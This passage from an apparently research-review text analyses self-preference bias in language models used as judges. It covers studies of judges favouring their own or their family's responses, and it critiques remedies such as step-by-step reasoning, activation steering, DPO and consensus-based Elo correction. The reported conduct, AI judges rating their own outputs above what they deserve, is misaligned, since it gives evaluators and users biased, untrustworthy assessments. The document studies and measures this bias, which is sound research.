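Exchanging judges, as in the matched designs, also works without an answer key, since every judge reads the same responses.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied this to model families. For each of 194 prompts, judges from four families compared responses from models in the same four families. Every judge compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own responses, so the experiment measures a preference for other models in the judge's family, not strict self-preference.

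For each judge and each family of responses, the researchers calculated support, the average share of the vote that the judge gave to that family. To measure family preference, they compared the support that a family received from its own judge with the support it received from the other three judges. They did not compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, because a judge from a strong family should prefer its own family's responses, which are better.

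| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average support for other families | Other judges' average support for this family | Difference within the judge | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

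All figures are in percent or percentage points, and the third column can be calculated from the second because each judge's support for the four families adds up to 200%. The differences within each judge closely follow how good each family's responses were (correlation 0.95), which makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair. Comparing judges with each other removes the effect of quality, and the Qwen and Yi judges then show the same degree of self-preference. Self-preference averages 6.7 points across the four families (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

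The researchers also checked the result with a regression that included human verdicts on 248 of the pairs. Adding the verdicts raised the estimated family preference only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale. This is expected because all four judges saw every response, so a response's quality had nothing to do with whether the judge was related to the model that wrote it.

A judge may still differ from the others for good reason. If a Gemma judge has information that the other three lack, it may correctly recognise a strong Gemma response that they overlook. It may also share a factual error with other Gemma models. The comparison shows that a judge scores its own family higher than other judges do, but not which scores are right.

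Familiarity seems to play a large part in family preference. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added log-probability to a regression, the estimated family preference fell by 61% but remained significant. This supports the earlier perplexity findings with newer models, although the researchers warn that 61% isn't the share of the preference that familiarity causes. They suggest varying a response's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

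Position bias may make the family preference look smaller than it is. The judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. The researchers counted every reversal as a tie, which removes any preference on that pair. When they kept only consistent verdicts, the average preference rose to 21.1 points, but those pairs aren't a representative sample.

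Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, made a similar comparison with actual self-judgments. Twelve image-capable models each captioned 4,500 pictures and scored the captions from all 12 models. The researchers first rescaled each judge's average scores to the same mean and spread, to make strict and lenient judges comparable. They then rescaled the 12 judges' scores for each model's captions in the same way, to remove differences in quality between models. After both steps, a positive score for a judge's own captions means that it rated them more highly than the average judge did.

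All 12 judges had positive numbers, and InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, 3.02. These numbers measure how much a judge's score for its own captions stands out from the other judges' scores, not how many points it adds. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3, which a judge would reach if the other 11 agreed exactly and it scored its own captions even slightly higher. InternVL's score for its own captions was therefore an outlier, but it could still be only slightly higher than the other judges' scores.

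### Why the methods disagree

The three methods give different results on whether better models are fairer judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, larger models have less self-preference. In the human-vote comparison, GPT-4 has the most. Among pairs of equal quality, there is no clear relationship. The experiments use different models and tasks, but the main error in each of the first two methods would also push its result in the direction observed. DBG scores count random guessing by small models as self-preference, and noisy human votes make strong models look biased. Without correcting for these errors, neither result is good evidence of how ability affects self-preference.

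They also differ on how common self-preference is. Comparisons between judges found self-preference or family preference in all 12 image models and all four families. Comparisons against an outside standard of quality gave mixed results, and about half of the 20 judges tested on pairs of equal quality favoured other models.

Both can be true because the two approaches measure different things. Comparisons between judges show whether a model rates its own responses higher than other models do, while comparisons with an outside standard show whether it rates them higher than they deserve. On AlpacaEval, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own responses a win rate 2.3 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B gave them, but 2.2 points lower than the panel did.

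A tendency that all judges share, such as undervaluing short responses, cancels out in a comparison between judges but not in a comparison with people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might therefore choose its own responses too rarely by an outside standard and still choose them more often than other judges would. To test this, all 20 models in that experiment could judge the pairs that contain Claude's responses. If the other judges chose those responses even less often than Claude did, its negative score would reflect a shared tendency, and Claude would still favor itself relative to the other judges.

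## Which remedies still work once the controls are applied

A remedy can reduce a judge's votes for its own wrong answers without making the judge any fairer. Suppose a judge supports its own response 90% of the time when that response is better and 50% of the time when it is worse (the harmful rate). It supports stand-in responses (other models' answers that also lost to the opponent's) 30% of the time. The table shows three hypothetical remedies that each lower the harmful rate from 50% to 30%.

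| Remedy | Support for own better response | Support for own worse response | Support for stand-ins' worse responses | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Improves the judge's accuracy | 92 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Pushes the judge away from its own text | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Removes favouritism only | 90 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The first remedy helps the judge reject wrong answers from every model, but the judge still supports its own wrong answers 20 points more than other models'. The second closes that gap but also removes 40 points of support that the judge's better responses had earned. All three remedies look the same in an experiment that reports only the harmful rate.

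### Reasoning before the verdict

The best-studied remedy is to have the judge write out its reasoning before it votes. Chen and colleagues tested this on five judges by having each one grade the same pairs of responses, but reason step by step before its verdict. On MATH500, this cut the harmful rate from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. They also replaced each judge with a reasoning model built on the same base, which writes a much longer chain of thought. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had a harmful rate of 34.6%.

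The longer reasoning is expensive. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B wrote about 126 tokens per verdict and its reasoning version about 796.

The comparison with reasoning models also changes the answers being judged, because each reasoning model graded its own answers instead of the original judge's. On the coding exercises, the harmful rate fell from 50.2% for Qwen2.5-32B to 5.4% for its reasoning version. But the percentages imply that the reasoning version lost at least 61 exercises to GPT-4o, while Qwen2.5-32B probably lost only 25. The extra failures may have been easy to spot, so better judging doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop.

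Having the original judge reason step by step is a cleaner test because the responses stay the same. The improvement for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500 is uncertain, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 36 questions, with failures falling from 21 to 16. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is more certain, with failures falling from 50 to 14 on the earlier estimate of 98 questions.

However, many of those 50 failures were probably ties, which the harmful rate seems to include, rather than the judge's votes for itself. Qwen2.5-7B's published self-votes could include at most 26 unearned ones, so at least 24 of the 50 failures would have been ties. If reasoning made the judge more consistent between the two orders, it would have removed those ties even if the judge had never favoured itself.

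### Retesting reasoning against stand-ins

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step experiment and also had the reasoning judges compare stand-in responses with the opponents' correct answers. The table compares their results with those of Chen and colleagues. Each cell gives the figure without reasoning, then with reasoning, in percent or percentage points.

| Judge and task | Harmful rate, Chen and colleagues | Support for own wrong answer, Roytburg and colleagues | Difference from stand-ins, Roytburg and colleagues |
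|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 29.5 → 22.8 | 32.9 → 16.2 | −4.7 → −7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 34.3 → 21.2 | 21.4 → 29.4 | −3.8 → +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 56.9 → 19.3 | 49.7 → 46.6 | +9.4 → +18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH500 | 59.5 → 27.0 | 35.7 → 45.9 | −2.8 → +18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 71.0 → 56.2 | 49.1 → 46.6 | +12.4 → +8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 48.1 → 41.2 | 35.5 → 46.0 | +0.3 → −12.2 |
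| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 73.4 → 68.5 | 65.4 → 68.2 | +23.3 → +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 63.6 → 40.4 | 52.8 → 48.1 | +10.3 → −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 68.4 → 63.3 | 60.0 → 69.6 | +12.9 → +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 76.0 → 57.1 | 67.6 → 69.3 | +17.1 → +10.3 |

Roytburg and colleagues call the effect of reasoning inconsistent, citing increased self-preference in Qwen models and a general rise on MMLU. The rise on MMLU is in the raw rates, which went up for four of the five judges. The paper's measure of favouritism, the difference from stand-ins, went down for all five judges on MMLU and for four of the five on the coding exercises. It went up mainly on MATH500, where it doubled for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from slightly negative to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

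On MATH500, the results for those two judges resemble those of the first invented remedy. With reasoning, their support for other models' wrong answers fell by 11 to 13 points, but support for their own wrong answers fell by only 3 points for one judge and rose by 10 for the other.

Judges repeating their own wrong answers could explain why mathematics and exam questions gave such different results. A judge that reasons may solve the problem again, reach its old wrong answer and vote for whichever response agrees with it. On a four-option exam, stand-ins often give the same wrong answer as the judge, so they gain votes too. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem vary much more, so usually only the judge's own response benefits. The results fit this explanation, as support for stand-ins rose by 8 to 23 points for every judge on MMLU and rose noticeably for none on MATH500. The same-answer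 control described earlier would test it directly.

The two teams also measure support differently, so one can find an improvement where the other finds none. For example, a judge that always picks the first response it sees will tie every comparison, so its harmful rate is 100% if ties count as failures. Its average support for its own wrong answers is 50%, because it picks them in one of the two orders. If reasoning made this judge consistent across both orders, it might pick its own wrong answer on half the questions and the correct answer on the other half. The harmful rate would then fall to 50%, while average support would stay at 50%.

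Even so, this can't fully reconcile the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. A judge that failed on about a fifth of the questions could hardly have given its own wrong answers 46.6% support on average, so the two reasoning experiments must have differed in some other way. Roytburg and colleagues also list far more comparisons with reasoning than without. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B has 887 with reasoning and 145 without. They may have counted each question once per opponent in the table with reasoning, but only once in the other. If so, the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, and the p-values with reasoning are too small because the same questions recur.

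Neither team reports how reasoning affected judges' votes for their own answers when those answers deserved to win. Chen and colleagues report only the rate of harmful self-preference and the length of the reasoning, and Roytburg and colleagues cover only questions where the judge's own answer should have lost. Reasoning is probably worth using because it seems to make judges more accurate, but the evidence that it reduces favouritism is limited to some tasks.

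### Steering the judge's activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which change from layer to layer. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at one layer while the model runs. This changes the model's behaviour without retraining it.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering to reduce self-preference in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama compared its own summaries of 1,000 news articles with those of GPT-3.5. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 because it performs about as well as Llama on this task. Three other models voted on which summary was better. The researchers discarded comparisons affected by position bias and sorted the rest into unearned self-votes, earned self-votes and votes for a better GPT-3.5 summary.

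They built the vectors in two ways:

- **Contrastive activation addition (CAA)** takes the average activations from examples where the judge was unbiased and subtracts the average from examples where it was biased.
- **Optimisation** starts with examples where the judge wrongly chose itself and adjusts the vector until the judge becomes more likely to choose the other summary.

They compared steering against a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference and against direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to prefer one output over another. The table gives the share of votes that each method reversed. The last column applies those shares to an invented judge that wrote the better summary in 50 of 100 comparisons. Before any remedy, it casts 45 earned and 25 unearned self-votes and correctly votes for the opponent 25 times, so 70 of its verdicts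 are correct. In the other five, it overlooks its own better summary. The calculation leaves those verdicts unchanged because the researchers didn't test such cases.

| Method | Unearned self-votes reversed | Earned self-votes reversed | Correct votes for the opponent reversed | Correct verdicts in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 49 |
| CAA, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 47 |
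| Optimisation, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61 |
| Optimisation, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% | 20 |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 75 |

Steering removed up to 97% of unearned self-votes, but this headline result is misleading on its own. The CAA vectors also reversed nearly as many earned self-votes, so they mostly made the judge vote for the other model. A judge that always voted for the other model would get 50 verdicts right in this example, about the same as the steered judge. DPO removed only half of the unearned self-votes, but it is the only method in the table that would improve the judge.

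Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that a single direction in the activations doesn't capture self-preference, and that earned and unearned votes may be represented differently. A simpler explanation for the optimised vectors' results is that the right choice in every example used to build them was the other model's summary, so a vector that always pushed the judge towards that summary would have met the goal. Including examples where the judge's own summary was better might prevent this. DPO training used all three kinds of vote, which may be why it preserved more of the correct ones.

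In the published results, the warning prompt reversed none of the judge's unearned self-votes but all of its earned ones. This is hard to believe, because the judge would have to identify its better summaries and then vote against exactly those. The result may contain an error, so it is weak evidence about how well warnings work.

The experiment also did not replace the judge's own summaries with stand-ins from another model. Applying the same vector while the judge compared two other models' summaries would show whether steering acts on self-preference or just disrupts judging in general.

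### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Another approach leaves the judges alone and corrects the ratings calculated from their votes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers. Each judge's votes produced a separate set of Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

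The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison can change a rating. With the usual K of 32, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust K and the result for each comparison. Its inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If these inputs suggest favouritism, the network might set K to 10 and count the win as 0.7, so the winner gains only 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points. Training uses no human labels; the network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

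The researchers then tested the trained network on 100 new prompts with human ratings. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The most self-favouring judge's rating of itself fell from 56% above the other judges' average to 4% above.

The plain average of the judges' original ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. Averaging is therefore the better choice for anyone who can afford to run all ten judges. The network is more useful for correcting a single judge when running the others would cost too much. All these correlations are imprecise because they compare ratings of only ten models.

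Moving judges' ratings towards their average works well when their errors point in different directions. If five judges overrate a model by 100 points and five underrate it by 100, their average is exactly right, and moving each rating halfway towards it cuts every error to 50 points.

Suppose nine judges overrate a wordy model by 100 points and the tenth rates it correctly. The average rating is then 90 points too high. Moving each judge's rating halfway towards the average reduces the nine judges' errors to 95 points but gives the tenth judge an error of 45. The total error stays at 900 points.

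Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may make well-calibrated judges less accurate and reinforce a bias that most judges share. They offer a proof that it reduces total bias, but the proof uses a simplified version of this averaging and guarantees only that the total won't rise.

A capability gap makes the problem worse for the strongest judge. If it rates its own answers highly because it detects strengths that weaker judges miss, the correction counts that accurate rating as favouritism. The drop from 56% to 4% therefore doesn't show how much of the original excess was justified.

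More agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy either. When the researchers removed the inputs based on the judge's own answer, the network made the judges agree slightly more than the full method did, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 they had without any correction.

### What a test of a remedy should report

A test should apply the remedy to responses whose quality is already known and report three figures:

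1. **Earned votes kept:** the share of the judge's votes for its own better responses that survive the remedy.
2. **Unearned votes removed:** the share of its votes for its own worse responses that switch to the opponent. Votes that become ties should be listed separately.
3. **Change relative to stand-ins:** the judge's extra support for its own worse responses after the remedy, minus the same figure before it. A negative number means less favouritism.

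For reasoning, the third figure is +9.5 points (18.9 − 9.4) for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 and −15.1 points (−4.8 − 10.3) for the same judge on MMLU. The steering experiment provides only the first two figures, and the consensus experiment provides none. Two remedies described earlier, rewording the judge's answers and having it vote separately on each of five qualities, need the same test.

The responses, opponents and stand-ins should stay the same before and after the remedy. Otherwise, a change in the questions could be mistaken for a change in the judge. The third figure needs more data than the others because it subtracts one uncertain difference from another. If each difference has a margin of error of 10 points and the two are independent, the change has a margin of about 14 points. Using the same questions both times usually reduces this margin, since a question that is unusually hard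 to judge affects both measurements.
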